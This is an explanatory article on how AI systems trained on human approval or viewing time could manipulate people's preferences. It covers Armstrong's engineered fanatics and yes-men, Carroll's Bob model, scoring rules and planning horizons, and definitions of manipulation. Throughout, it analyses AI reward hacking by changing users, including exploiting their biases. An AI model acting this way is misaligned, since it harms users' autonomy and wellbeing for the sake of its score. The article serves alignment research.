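# How an AI could manipulate human preferences by producing fanatics or yes-men, and how this could be detected

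## Why an AI told to satisfy people might change them instead

Many AI systems work towards a score that depends on what people want. A video site may rank its videos by how long each viewer is likely to watch, and companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. People's wants change, and the system can be one cause, but designers usually assume that wants stay fixed while the system learns to meet them. Such a system can therefore raise its score by serving people better or by changing them so that they are easier to satisfy.

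Changing people in this way can amount to *preference manipulation*, changing what a person wants by a process that bypasses or damages their ability to judge the change. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described two kinds of person such a system might produce. An engineered fanatic is committed to one goal that is easy for the AI to satisfy, and a yes-man agrees to whatever the AI proposes. Both cases raise the question of why a system built to satisfy people would gain anything by altering them.

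### Preferences, scores and stand-ins

A *preference* is what a person wants or values, and it may change over time. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. If someone prefers tea to coffee, any rule that gives tea the larger number describes that preference.

A *reward function* is the scoring rule that an AI maximises, whether engineers wrote it or the AI learned it in training. The AI's *policy* is its plan for what to do in every situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected score. Ideally, the reward function would match the utility function of the person the AI serves. Designers cannot measure that utility function directly, so they use a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in such as stated approval, clicks or viewing time.

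Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often confuse what someone wants for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Viewing time is a proxy with a different flaw. In the model of *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user decides rationally whether to open a recommended item, but impulse determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm is rewarded for the length of the stay, which is separate from the user's benefit. A recommender that maximises viewing time therefore maximises the part of the user's behaviour that they have thought about least.

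A better proxy would reduce these errors, but the AI would still have a reason to change people. Even if the proxy perfectly measured how well the world matches what a person wants at the time of measurement, the AI could raise the score by changing the person's wants to fit the world, and the higher score would be accurate.

### How changeable people are

Armstrong starts from the idea that drugs, brain surgery, extreme propaganda and other methods can give people any, or almost any, set of values. He expects an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences to change those preferences if it can. In *Rationalising humans*, he similarly argues that an agent that learns a person's values, but can also coerce the person into behaving differently, would change the person's reward function into one that is much easier to maximise.

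Taken literally, the premise is a very strong assumption. Drugs and surgery can alter what someone wants, but installing a chosen set of values is harder than disturbing the existing ones. Armstrong asserts that values can be installed this way but doesn't demonstrate it.

The evidence on milder influences is mixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews work in psychology, economics and sociology and sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Short-term wants change easily. Hunger and arousal affect how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Choosing an option can also make people value it more afterwards, though mostly when their initial preference was weak or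 uncertain. Abstract values such as security and benevolence are more persistent. They differ between generations, but the surveys cited in the paper link those differences to economic security and to the conditions people live through when young, so this kind of change is slow.

The argument can work with a much weaker premise than Armstrong's, though. The AI only has to be able to make one change that leaves the person easier to satisfy, and slightly shifting a weak preference may be enough.

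Manipulation is also easier because methods that infer a reward function from behaviour pick up more than values. Such a method may infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose, or from a reader's clicks that the reader wants clickbait. Hunger, bias and mistaken beliefs also affect the learned function. An AI could therefore raise its score by influencing a person's hunger, biases or beliefs, without changing anything the person would call a value.

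### Bob and the conspiracy videos

An AI might manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how to define and measure such manipulation. Micah Carroll, the lead author, later worked with other colleagues to build a formal model that shows when an AI gains by changing a person.

The model starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and a reward function scores the result. The standard version uses the same reward function throughout. Carroll's version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ. This is everything about the person that affects how they would judge the AI's behaviour, which may include beliefs and moods as well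 as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's θ.

In the simplest example, a man called Bob starts with ordinary views and a strong dislike of conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can leave him alone or show him a conspiracy video. Under his original preferences, a step without a video scores 10 and a step with one scores −100. But a video turns him into a believer, and under a believer's preferences each further video scores +100 and each step without one scores −100.

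Suppose the AI's total is the sum of these scores, and that Bob's preferences at each step determine the score for that step. Over one step, leaving him alone scores 10 and showing him videos scores −100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and 0, because the second video's score only cancels the first one's. Over three steps, they are 30 and 100, and the videos' lead then grows by 90 with every step. The videos would still first take the lead at the third step if leaving him alone scored anything from 0 to 33 per step.

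One video would not convert a real Bob, since studies often find conspiracy beliefs stable in both individuals and whole populations. But slower conversion only delays the point at which showing him the videos gives a higher total score. If it took twenty videos at −100 each to make him a believer, the same calculation would put that point at the 45th step, which is not a long time on a site that someone visits daily.

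### Which Bob does the judging

When a person changes, somebody has to decide which version of the person supplies the scores. Write R(θ; s, a) for the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to action a in situation s. Under *real-time scoring*, the rule in the sums above, the AI maximises the total of R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ) over all steps t, where θₜ is the person's state at step t. *Final scoring* judges every step by the person's state at the end. *Initial scoring* judges every step by θ₀, their state at the start. For a plan of three steps, Bob's numbers give these totals:

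| Scoring rule | Leave Bob alone | Show him videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |
| Initial, Bob not yet a believer | 30 | −300 |
| Initial, Bob already a believer | −300 | 300 |

Final scoring is the worst of the three methods for Bob, although the idea behind it is reasonable, since people often judge better in hindsight. The converted Bob looks back and approves even of the video that converted him, which removes the plan's one large penalty. Conversion now scores higher, by 100 to 10, even when the AI looks only one step ahead. Training chatbots on human ratings loosely resembles this method, because a rater reads a whole answer before scoring it, and the answer may have changed the rater's opinion by then.

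Initial scoring judges everything by Bob's original preferences, so the AI gains nothing from a converted Bob's enthusiasm, and the best policy is to leave him alone. This protects Bob only if θ₀ captures his preferences from before any conversion. If engineers fit the reward function after an earlier recommender has already made him a believer, the best policy is to show him videos forever. If he drifted back to his old views, that policy would convert him again, because his present opinion carries no weight in the score. Carroll et al. call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, since a believer will probably ask for more videos.

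Initial scoring can also push a person away from the preferences it is supposed to protect. The model's example adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he has never acted on this ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it, and his new preferences will score that life at −10 per step. But his initial preferences rank the life of a poet highest, so the best policy under initial scoring is to get him writing and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes. The AI is not rewarded for changing his preferences. The change is a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted.

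Other scoring rules try to avoid influence by comparing Bob with who he would have become without the AI, but they have their own problems.

If the −100 from the old Bob and the +100 from the new Bob lie on a common scale, the later rewards can offset the one bad step, and perhaps the AI ought to convert him. A defender of real-time scoring could argue on this basis that the example proves nothing. But philosophers and economists dispute whether such sums across a person's different selves mean anything. The two Bobs can't settle the question by adjusting their numbers, because the old Bob could raise his penalty until conversion lowered the total score, the new Bob could raise his reward in response, and they could continue this without end.

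In a variant that shows the problem with real-time scoring more clearly, a person's original preferences score inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while their altered preferences score them at 25 and 20 respectively. Either way, the person would rather the AI did nothing. Real-time scoring still favours influence at every step except the last, because the altered person scores both options higher. The AI therefore overrides a wish that both versions of the person share, in order to keep them in the state where they are easier to please.

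We also can't tell good influence from bad by the scores alone. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and the AI can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and peace and quiet at 10. Once she has some energy, she scores nudges at +100 and their absence at −100. Her case is mathematically the same as Bob's, so someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone can't get both answers from any formula based on these numbers.

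### How far ahead the AI plans

The AI's *planning horizon* is the number of steps that count towards its total. Under real-time scoring, the AI leaves Bob alone if its horizon is only one or two steps, which suggests keeping the horizon short. But a short horizon fails in other cases, because the horizon's length affects influence in several ways at once.

A system that optimises over a longer horizon can learn more ways to influence people. If changing someone takes ten steps, a system that optimises over five cannot complete the change in training, so it cannot learn that the change leads to more reward. The same limit applies to good influence, such as teaching someone a difficult concept.

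A longer horizon also gives the AI time to make up for the steps it uses to influence a person instead of serving them. Bob's first video is a small example of such a step.

The remaining effect runs the other way, because a longer horizon makes the system account for harm that arrives late. Clickbait is the clearest example. A misleading headline earns a click now, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations and lowers the reader's later scores. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one that looks further ahead picks ordinary news because it scores higher in total. The second system switches to clickbait only on its last step, when losing the reader's trust can no longer lower its score. Here influence raises the total score only over a short horizon, so shortening the horizon makes the problem worse. YouTube explored longer horizons partly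 for this reason. But a horizon long enough to remove clickbait may also make room for slower strategies, such as encouraging addictive use.

All of these effects can appear in a single case. In one of the model's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence takes two steps to work and earns −10 at each of them, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the altered person gradually tires of it. Over a horizon of H steps, doing nothing totals H, while influence totals −½H² + 11½H − 41 for horizons of two or more. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step. From two to five steps it is possible but earns less than doing nothing (4 against 5 at five steps). From six to fifteen steps it earns more, and from sixteen onwards it earns less again, starting with 15 against 16. An engineer who tested this system at horizons of three and twenty would find no incentive to influence at either,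 and could easily conclude that there was none in between.

A theorem gives conditions under which a long horizon does guarantee the incentive. It covers settings with a finite number of situations, no randomness and two possible sets of preferences, the original and the altered. In a situation the AI can reach, one particular action permanently alters the person's preferences. Suppose that, once the person has changed, some policy earns a higher long-run average score per step than the best policy that never changes them, by some fixed margin. Then, under real-time scoring, every optimal policy changes the person if the horizon is long enough.

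The proof is fairly simple. Reaching and taking the altering action requires a limited number of steps, so the loss is fixed, while the advantage afterwards grows in proportion to the horizon. The advantage therefore exceeds the loss when the horizon is long enough.

The condition on averages is the formal version of "easier to satisfy", and the result depends mostly on it. The assumption that the change is permanent matters too. People get bored, hear from friends and change their minds back, and an AI that had to keep working to maintain the change might never see a net gain. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. It does show that the result for Bob isn't specific to his numbers, and that a designer who lengthens the horizon to make a system more capable may pass the threshold without noticing.

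Even knowing the horizon can be hard. A recommender might pick one video at a time, always the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the rest of the session. Its predictions already account for later steps, because viewing time for the session depends on what the viewer and the recommender do next, even though the system appears to look only one step ahead. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on data generated by the system's own recommendations, its choices can converge on those of a system that plans the entire session. This requires accurate predictions and an audience that behaves consistently, and real sites may have neither.

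### An incentive without an intention

None of this requires the AI to intend anything, or even to represent the person as something it could change. Carroll's model defines influence by a policy's effects, without reference to purpose. A policy *influences* a person if their reward functions develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. A scoring rule creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy under that rule influences the person.

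The definition is deliberately broad. Suppose an AI's score depends only on how random its actions are. If random actions happened to change people's preferences, the AI would still have an incentive for influence under this definition, because succeeding at its task would cause the change. Other researchers say an AI has an incentive only if it could do better by controlling the person's preferences directly. By that narrower test, the random AI has no incentive, and the change it causes is a side effect.

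The narrower test is more useful for assigning blame, or for finding the part of a training set-up that rewards manipulation. The broader test suits a designer who wants to know what will happen to users, because a system can distort what people want as a by-product of pursuing another goal, and this is no better for them than deliberate distortion. However, the broader test also flags harmless and even welcome changes.

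Even when changing people's preferences is the best policy under a scoring rule, training may never find that policy, particularly if converting people is slow and the early steps seem only to lower the score. By contrast, clickbait is rewarded from the first click, so a ranking system will find it just by repeating what earned clicks before, even with no model of its readers' minds.

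## Two ways to make a person easy to satisfy: the fanatic and the yes-man

Bob could change only from sceptic to believer. An AI that could change people in several ways would also have to choose among them, and in a short blog post dated 2 June 2017, Armstrong considered which it would choose. While looking for a way to detect manipulation, he thought of a test that would expose an AI that turned people into engineered fanatics, but then saw that the AI might instead turn them into yes-men, whom the test would miss. The post has no worked example, but it describes the faulty objective precisely enough to show how it could produce both kinds of person.

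### An objective that contains the person's agreement

Engineers who want an AI to satisfy someone's preferences, but don't know what those preferences are, might list the candidates and leave the choice to the person. For every candidate utility function u, the AI should maximise u if the person agrees to u. Armstrong treats this as the typical way for the instruction "satisfy human preferences" to fail. In symbols:

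R = Σ Iᵤ · u, added up over every u in U

U is the list of candidates u, each of which scores outcomes by one possible goal, such as having a good garden. Iᵤ equals 1 if the person agrees to u and 0 otherwise. Σ means we add up the results, and R is the total that the AI maximises. When the person agrees to exactly one candidate, every other term is 0 and R is that candidate's score.

The formula works as intended if the AI can't affect the switches. If it can, the AI gets the largest R by switching on whichever u it can raise highest. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a formula of the same shape and requires that the AI's actions not affect how likely each switch is to be on.

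They illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with a robot at a concert venue. At the door it decides who gets an over-18 wristband, and later it serves at the bar. It gains 1 point for serving a drink to a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a customer without one. It also loses 1 point each time it asks for ID. Human staff check one in a hundred of the customers it didn't ask, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point for it.

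In this model, a customer who looks under 18 has a two-in-three chance of being under 18. Refusing that customer a wristband is worth 0 on average, while giving one is worth about 0.99 because the robot can almost always sell a drink afterwards, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. Each part of the reward works well alone. A robot scored only on its choices at the door gives wristbands to people who look old enough, and one scored only on its choices at the bar serves only people with wristbands. In Armstrong's formula, the person's agreement has the same role as the wristband, since it decides which reward counts and the AI can produce it.

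AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the same fault a year earlier in *User maximization* (2016). Suppose an AI maximises the probability that the user's instructions get carried out. If the formula treats those instructions as a variable rather than a constant, the engineers have told the AI to get the user to give easier instructions.

An AI that treated agreement only as evidence of what a person wants would have less to gain from changing those wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that start uncertain about what people want and learn it from how they behave. If a person's wants are settled before the machine acts, talking the person into a new hobby reveals nothing about those wants and earns the machine no reward. But Russell counts the fact that preferences can change among the open problems, including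 how to avoid rewarding AI systems for making preferences easier to satisfy.

*When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* (Armstrong, 2017) applies this worry to such a machine. A person values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. The AI can suggest opening or closing the window. It can also suggest a video about mountain climbing, which makes the person want fresh air and raises the value of an open window to 4, or a search for local pollution figures, which frightens the person irrationally and raises the value of a closed window to 3. The video scores highest, and the AI needs only rough guesses at these numbers to select it. To avoid the video, the AI would need a theory of human bias under which the new enthusiasm for fresh air doesn't count. Armstrong doubts that the AI will learn that theory by watching people's choices, because people have no complete set of true values that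 could make the theory correct.

### Ada's garden

The window example changes one small preference. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the AI can choose between the two larger changes. Ada wants a garden, and the AI can satisfy that wish to a level of 5. It could satisfy her to a level of 9 if she wanted a stamp collection instead, or 8 if she wanted a coin collection.

If the AI makes Ada a fanatic for one hobby, it permanently sets that hobby's switch to 1 and the others to 0. This has a cost of 2 for either hobby. If it makes her a yes-man, it can turn on any switch by naming the matching goal, and it can name a different goal tomorrow. This has a cost of 1.

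Leaving Ada as she is scores 5. Making her a stamp fanatic scores 9 − 2 = 7, and making her a coin fanatic scores 8 − 2 = 6. Making her a yes-man and proposing stamps scores 9 − 1 = 8, so the AI does that.

This sum assumes that Ada agrees to one goal at a time. Armstrong's formula doesn't require that, and if the AI could supply all three goals, a yes-man who agreed to them all would be worth 5 + 9 + 8 = 22, before any deduction for changing her. The sum also assumes that a point of garden is worth the same as a point of stamps, but utility functions have no natural common scale. If the engineers halved every number for stamps and coins, they would describe the same tastes, but stamps would be worth 4.5 and the AI would gain nothing by changing Ada. Armstrong's sensitivity test, which a later section examines, relies on this.

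It also matters whether Ada can be half converted. Armstrong and O'Rourke let a switch take values between 0 and 1, which they read as probabilities, but we could also read them as degrees of commitment. Suppose Ada's commitment to stamps is p and her commitment to the garden is 1 − p. If the AI can provide both, it scores 9p + 5(1 − p) before costs, so every small push towards stamps raises its score a little. If it can provide only one, it scores the larger of 9p and 5(1 − p), which falls from 5 to about 3.2 as p rises from 0 to 5/14, then climbs to 9. A half-hearted collector gives this AI a lower score than either a gardener or a fanatic. A system that learns by small steps might never get past the dip, while one that plans ahead would keep pushing Ada through it.

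### When each change pays

With no uncertainty and nobody else trying to influence Ada, a fanatic and a yes-man both bring the AI 9 before subtracting the effort of changing her, so it makes whichever takes less effort. Neither is worth making if the effort exceeds 4, the difference between stamps and the garden. In practice, either could take less effort. It may be easier to wear down someone's resistance than to give them a passion for stamps. On the other hand, a person who will agree to anything, including things they used to find repugnant, has changed more deeply than a person with a new hobby.

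A yes-man has another advantage when the AI doesn't yet know which goal will be easiest. Suppose one of the two hobbies will turn out to be worth 9 and the other 3, with equal chances, and the AI must change Ada before it finds out which. A fanatic for either hobby is then worth 6 on average, or 4 after subtracting what it takes to change her, which is less than the garden. A yes-man is still worth 8, because the AI can wait and propose the better hobby. This advantage shrinks if the AI can wait before changing her at all, since a fanatic made after it learns which hobby is better is worth 7 again. The advantage grows if the easiest goal keeps changing, because the AI can redirect a yes-man without further effort but would have to change a fanatic again for each new goal.

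The AI has more reason to create a fanatic when others can also influence Ada. Advertisers, relatives and competing AI systems may make their own proposals to her. If half the time they persuade her to do something worth only 1 to the AI, the yes-man plan is worth an average of 5, or 4 net. The stamp fanatic ignores them and is still worth 7. If rivals succeed with probability q, the yes-man is worth 8 − 8q. This falls below the stamp fanatic's 7, reversing the AI's choice, once q exceeds one in eight, and below the garden's 5 once q exceeds three in eight.

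| Plan | Goals known, no rivals | Easiest hobby unknown | Rivals succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ada her garden | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Make a stamp fanatic | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Make a coin fanatic | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Make a yes-man | 8 | 8 | 4 |

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that fanatical movements have fervent followers and have historically tended to survive upheaval, but that they also reason poorly and struggle to build broad coalitions. Their survival is some evidence that real fanatics resist influence, which supports the last column of the table. But members of a movement keep each other loyal, and a lone stamp fanatic has no fellow members to do this. A fanatic would also resist the AI if it later had reason to turn her to something else.

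The AI could also use the two changes in sequence. Suppose it doesn't know which hobby is easiest and rivals are on their way. A fanatic and a yes-man are each worth 4, and leaving Ada alone is worth 5. But if the AI makes her a yes-man now, learns which hobby is easiest, and makes her a fanatic for it before the rivals arrive, it scores 9 − 1 − 2 = 6. The second step might lower the score by less than 2, since a yes-man would agree to it.

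### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the AI turns Ada into a zealot whose only value is obedience to it. She fits the definition of a fanatic, because obedience is a single goal that the AI can satisfy just by giving orders, and also that of a yes-man, because she agrees to stamps, coins or anything else the AI proposes. The formula counts her as a fanatic if "Ada obeys the AI" is on the list U. If it isn't, the formula counts her as a yes-man, provided that saying yes is enough to count as agreement.

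The zealot would suit the AI better than the yes-man of the earlier example, because the AI could redirect her at will and rivals could not. Whether a yes-man is vulnerable to rivals therefore depends on how the AI produced the agreement. Dulling Ada's judgement in general would make her receptive to everyone's proposals, while making her devoted to one source would lead her to reject proposals from others.

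A person made content with anything is as easy to satisfy as possible, but fits neither definition well. If a drug left Ada equally delighted by a garden, a stamp album or an empty yard, she wouldn't be a fanatic, because she wouldn't be committed to any goal. She wouldn't be a yes-man either, since she might turn down every proposal the AI made and be just as happy.

In the formula, her u gives every outcome the same number. That number is arbitrary, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which outcomes a person prefers. If the engineers happened to set it at 9, the AI would gain by drugging her whenever the penalty for doing so was below 4. If they set it at 0, the AI would never gain by drugging her. So a designer who checks only for fanatics and yes-men could miss this change, and whether the AI makes it may depend on a number that nobody chose carefully.

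*Rationalising humans* raises a different problem, which arises when an agent can surgically alter a person. Unless the person is already perfectly rational, the agent scores higher by turning them into a flawless maximiser of some reward, even if that reward is the person's own. Ada would still want her garden and would have no new goal, but she would pursue it with complete efficiency. She would be a fanatic only in the sense that nothing gets in the way of that goal. This would be fine if the reward function captured everything she cares about, but Armstrong worries that many people also value their identity and freedom from coercion, which are hard to write into a reward function. A commenter on the post replied that an AI which truly understood Ada's wish not to become such a creature would leave her alone, but that its search would still be looking for gaps in its model of her wishes.

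Someone who knowingly delegates one decision is a much easier case, although her answers alone wouldn't distinguish her from a yes-man. Ada might ask the AI to select her pension fund and accept whatever it picks. The AI hasn't changed her. She chose to delegate with her judgement intact, the arrangement covers one matter, and she can end it. The distinction becomes less clear if the AI encourages her to hand over one decision after another until she can no longer tell good choices from bad. Researchers have looked for this kind of deference in real conversations with chatbots.

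The hardest case to classify is a person whose existing belief the AI merely amplifies. Ada could become surer that pesticides kill bees without gaining a new goal. But if the belief grows into a commitment that crowds out her other interests and is easy for the AI to serve, she meets the definition of an engineered fanatic, even though she was already leaning that way. Her earlier leaning makes the change easier for the AI to produce and harder to spot, since her friends will notice only that she has become more intense. The definition doesn't specify how intense the commitment must be.

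The closest simulation of an engineered fanatic is a case of this kind. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested a recommender that used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much long-run reward each action leads to. The system consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, and its later recommendations then succeeded more reliably because they matched the polarised opinions. As with Bob, the reward for influencing users came later.

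The users and their capacity for polarisation were simulated, though. The result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find this opportunity where it exists, but not how often it exists with real viewers. Russell goes further and claims that algorithms that maximise clicks on social media will learn to make people's clicks more predictable. He cites a magazine article in support, and says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation.

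### How knowledge of irrationality lowers the cost

Ada's example fixes the costs at 2 and 1, but real costs would depend on what the AI knows about her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that the most dangerous thing for an AI to know about a person is how they depart from rationality. An AI with its own goals that knows only Ada's values has to offer her something she values in exchange for what it seeks. An AI that knows only her irrationalities doesn't know what to offer her, so they write that it "can (and must)" exploit those irrationalities.

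A simulated video site illustrates this. Each day the recommender selects one of 1,000 videos and earns 1 if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers describe a video's content, such as its genre and story, and another five describe its tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has five matching numbers for tastes and five for weaknesses. If D is the distance between the video's content and the user's tastes, and T is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the probability that the user finishes the video is e^(−D² − T²). The user's own benefit from watching doesn't depend on the tricks. It is 10 − 100D², compared with 0 for doing something else.

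Suppose one video matches the user's tastes exactly (D² = 0), but its tricks miss (T² = 0.5). It benefits the user by 10 and has a 61% chance of being finished. A second video has D² = 0.2 and perfectly aimed tricks. It harms the user by 10 but has an 82% chance of being finished, so the recommender ranks it higher.

In the simulation, averaged over 150 users, a recommender that knew both tastes and weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with a score of about −2.4. A recommender built to select whatever the user would like best got users to finish only 46%, but left them with a score of about +3. Systems that started with only one kind of knowledge were equally good at getting videos watched, because the formula treats D and T alike, so the simulation is not evidence that tricks work better than quality. Its users lose out because Gorman and Armstrong assume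 that tricks are worth nothing to the viewer and that watching is worthwhile only when a video closely matches the viewer's tastes. Both assumptions are reasonable for cliff-hangers, but the exact figures depend on them.

Nobody's preferences change in this model, either. The recommender exploits existing weaknesses without altering them, and Gorman and Armstrong mention amplified and distorted preferences only as further harms that the model leaves out. Still, knowing a person's weaknesses should make it easier to produce a fanatic or a yes-man. If an AI knows nothing of Ada's biases, making her a fanatic might take 6 units of effort and making her a yes-man 5, for scores of 3 and 4, both lower than her garden's. If it then learns when she is tired, whom she trusts and which kinds of leading question work on her, and this halves the effort, the scores rise to 6 and 6.5, and both options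 outscore her garden.

Some changes may take almost no effort, at least where the score depends on what people say they want. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites an old American survey in which only 36% of people agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When the interviewers asked first about American journalists in the Soviet Union, agreement rose to 73%. Many of those people had probably never thought much about the matter, and reordering two questions wouldn't turn them into fanatics. But if an AI needs Ada to agree to only one proposal, and it knows which order of questions will get her to say yes, it doesn't have to make her a fanatic or more agreeable in general.

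It is much less certain that a method as easy could produce a complete yes-man. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, imagines a pleasant ten-minute conversation that brainwashes people into "perfectly obedient sheep". He accepts that no human can do this to most people, but argues that an AI might, since people have fallen in love in less than ten minutes. Falling in love is a weak comparison because it happens only to some people with certain others, nobody can cause it on demand, and it leaves most of a person's values in place.

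Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn people's values directly, rather than learning their biases first and then inferring their values from behaviour. This is difficult in practice because many combinations of values and biases can produce the same behaviour. A system that learns from behaviour therefore needs extra assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and those assumptions are themselves knowledge of human irrationality. Withholding such knowledge from a system may also only delay the problem. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the recommender that began with only the user's tastes initially offered better-suited videos. It then learned the user's weaknesses from which videos the user did and didn't finish, and its recommendations became steadily worse for the user.

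## How manipulation differs from persuasion and teaching

An AI that knows when Ada is tired and whom she trusts might use that knowledge to turn her from gardening to stamp collecting. A friend who collects stamps might do the same by showing her an album and explaining the designs, and Ada could end up with the same new preference. If the AI manipulated her and the friend didn't, the difference must lie in how each influenced her, why they did it, or what harm it did her. Writers on manipulation disagree about which of these matters.

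### Forms of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines *persuasion* as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Rational persuasion* does this with relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader is open about their goal, and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Good teaching mostly works this way, although pupils also have to take some things on trust.

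*Manipulation* deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. *Coercion* restricts a person's choices by force, and *nudging* changes how the options are presented.

Suppose the AI is steering Ada towards stamps. If it explains what collectors enjoy and admits that it is trying to interest her, it uses rational persuasion. If it falsely tells her that her soil is toxic, it deceives her. If it controls her shopping account and refuses to order seeds, it coerces her, at least if she can't get them elsewhere. If it puts the stamp catalogue above the seed catalogue on her screen, it nudges her. If it waits until she is tired and lonely before mentioning the friends she could make at the stamp club, it manipulates her, even if everything it says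 about the club is true.

Under these definitions, manipulation is a kind of persuasion, so evidence that a model is persuasive doesn't show that it manipulated anyone. Other writers treat the two as separate, as people do in everyday speech.

Nudges are the most disputed form. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level influences what people eat, but defenders of nudging point out that something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, March 2026 version) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a competitor for a job out of the door. Similarly, a recommender has to put some video first, but this doesn't settle whether it may choose the one that best exploits the viewer.

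### What manipulation does to reasoning

Most philosophical definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Hardly any real manipulation bypasses reason completely, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has thought about it, and the thinking is part of why they gave in. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then includes wearing a suit to an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

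The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this way. A teenager who nags for a phone may do none of this, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative. Definitions based on pressure include the teenager, as well as a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, but they leave out manipulation that works by trickery alone.

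Noggle has since tried to unite the trickery and pressure accounts by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be adopting a faulty mental state, as in trickery, or acting against one's own better judgement, as in pressure. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He lists typical features of manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, and says that cases can have more or fewer of them, with no sharp boundary.

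Preference manipulation changes what a person wants by bypassing or damaging their ability to judge the change. This definition is closest to the accounts of manipulation based on reason. It includes influence that makes people reason worse without bypassing their reasoning entirely. Unlike DeepMind's definition, it doesn't require intent, so it can cover systems that find manipulative strategies by trial and error.

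The brain surgery in Armstrong's premise is what philosophers of free will call *global manipulation*, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states. It would count as manipulation under almost any definition. Conversations, videos and search results are much harder to classify.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues examine four criteria that could apply to a machine: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

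Engineers can check whether an AI has an incentive to influence someone by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the AI's action through the person's mental state to the AI's reward, the AI has an incentive to control that state. The diagram correctly flags a recommender whose reward depends on how long people keep watching. But it also flags a tutoring system that chooses maths exercises, because that system is rewarded for changing what students believe, which is its purpose. A diagram of rewards alone also misses a chatbot that learned guilt trips from novels in its training data, since it may use them whether or not it is rewarded for them.

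Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Their co-author Hal Ashton has proposed a test based on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. A recommender that shows a harmful video once while trying things at random would rightly not count as intending the harm, whereas one that planned to show the video because of its effect would. However, a ranking system that comes to promote clickbait without planning to would not count either, although it harms readers just as much. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent even in systems that do plan.

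Some definitions of human manipulation don't require intent. The philosopher Michael Klenk counts influence as manipulation if the manipulator disregards whether the method shows the other person any reason to think or act differently. This describes training a ranking system on clicks well, because a click obtained by a trick earns the same reward as a click on a good article. But Klenk considers this disregard a kind of negligence, and the company that chose the reward is more plausibly negligent than the ranking system.

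*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree to it.

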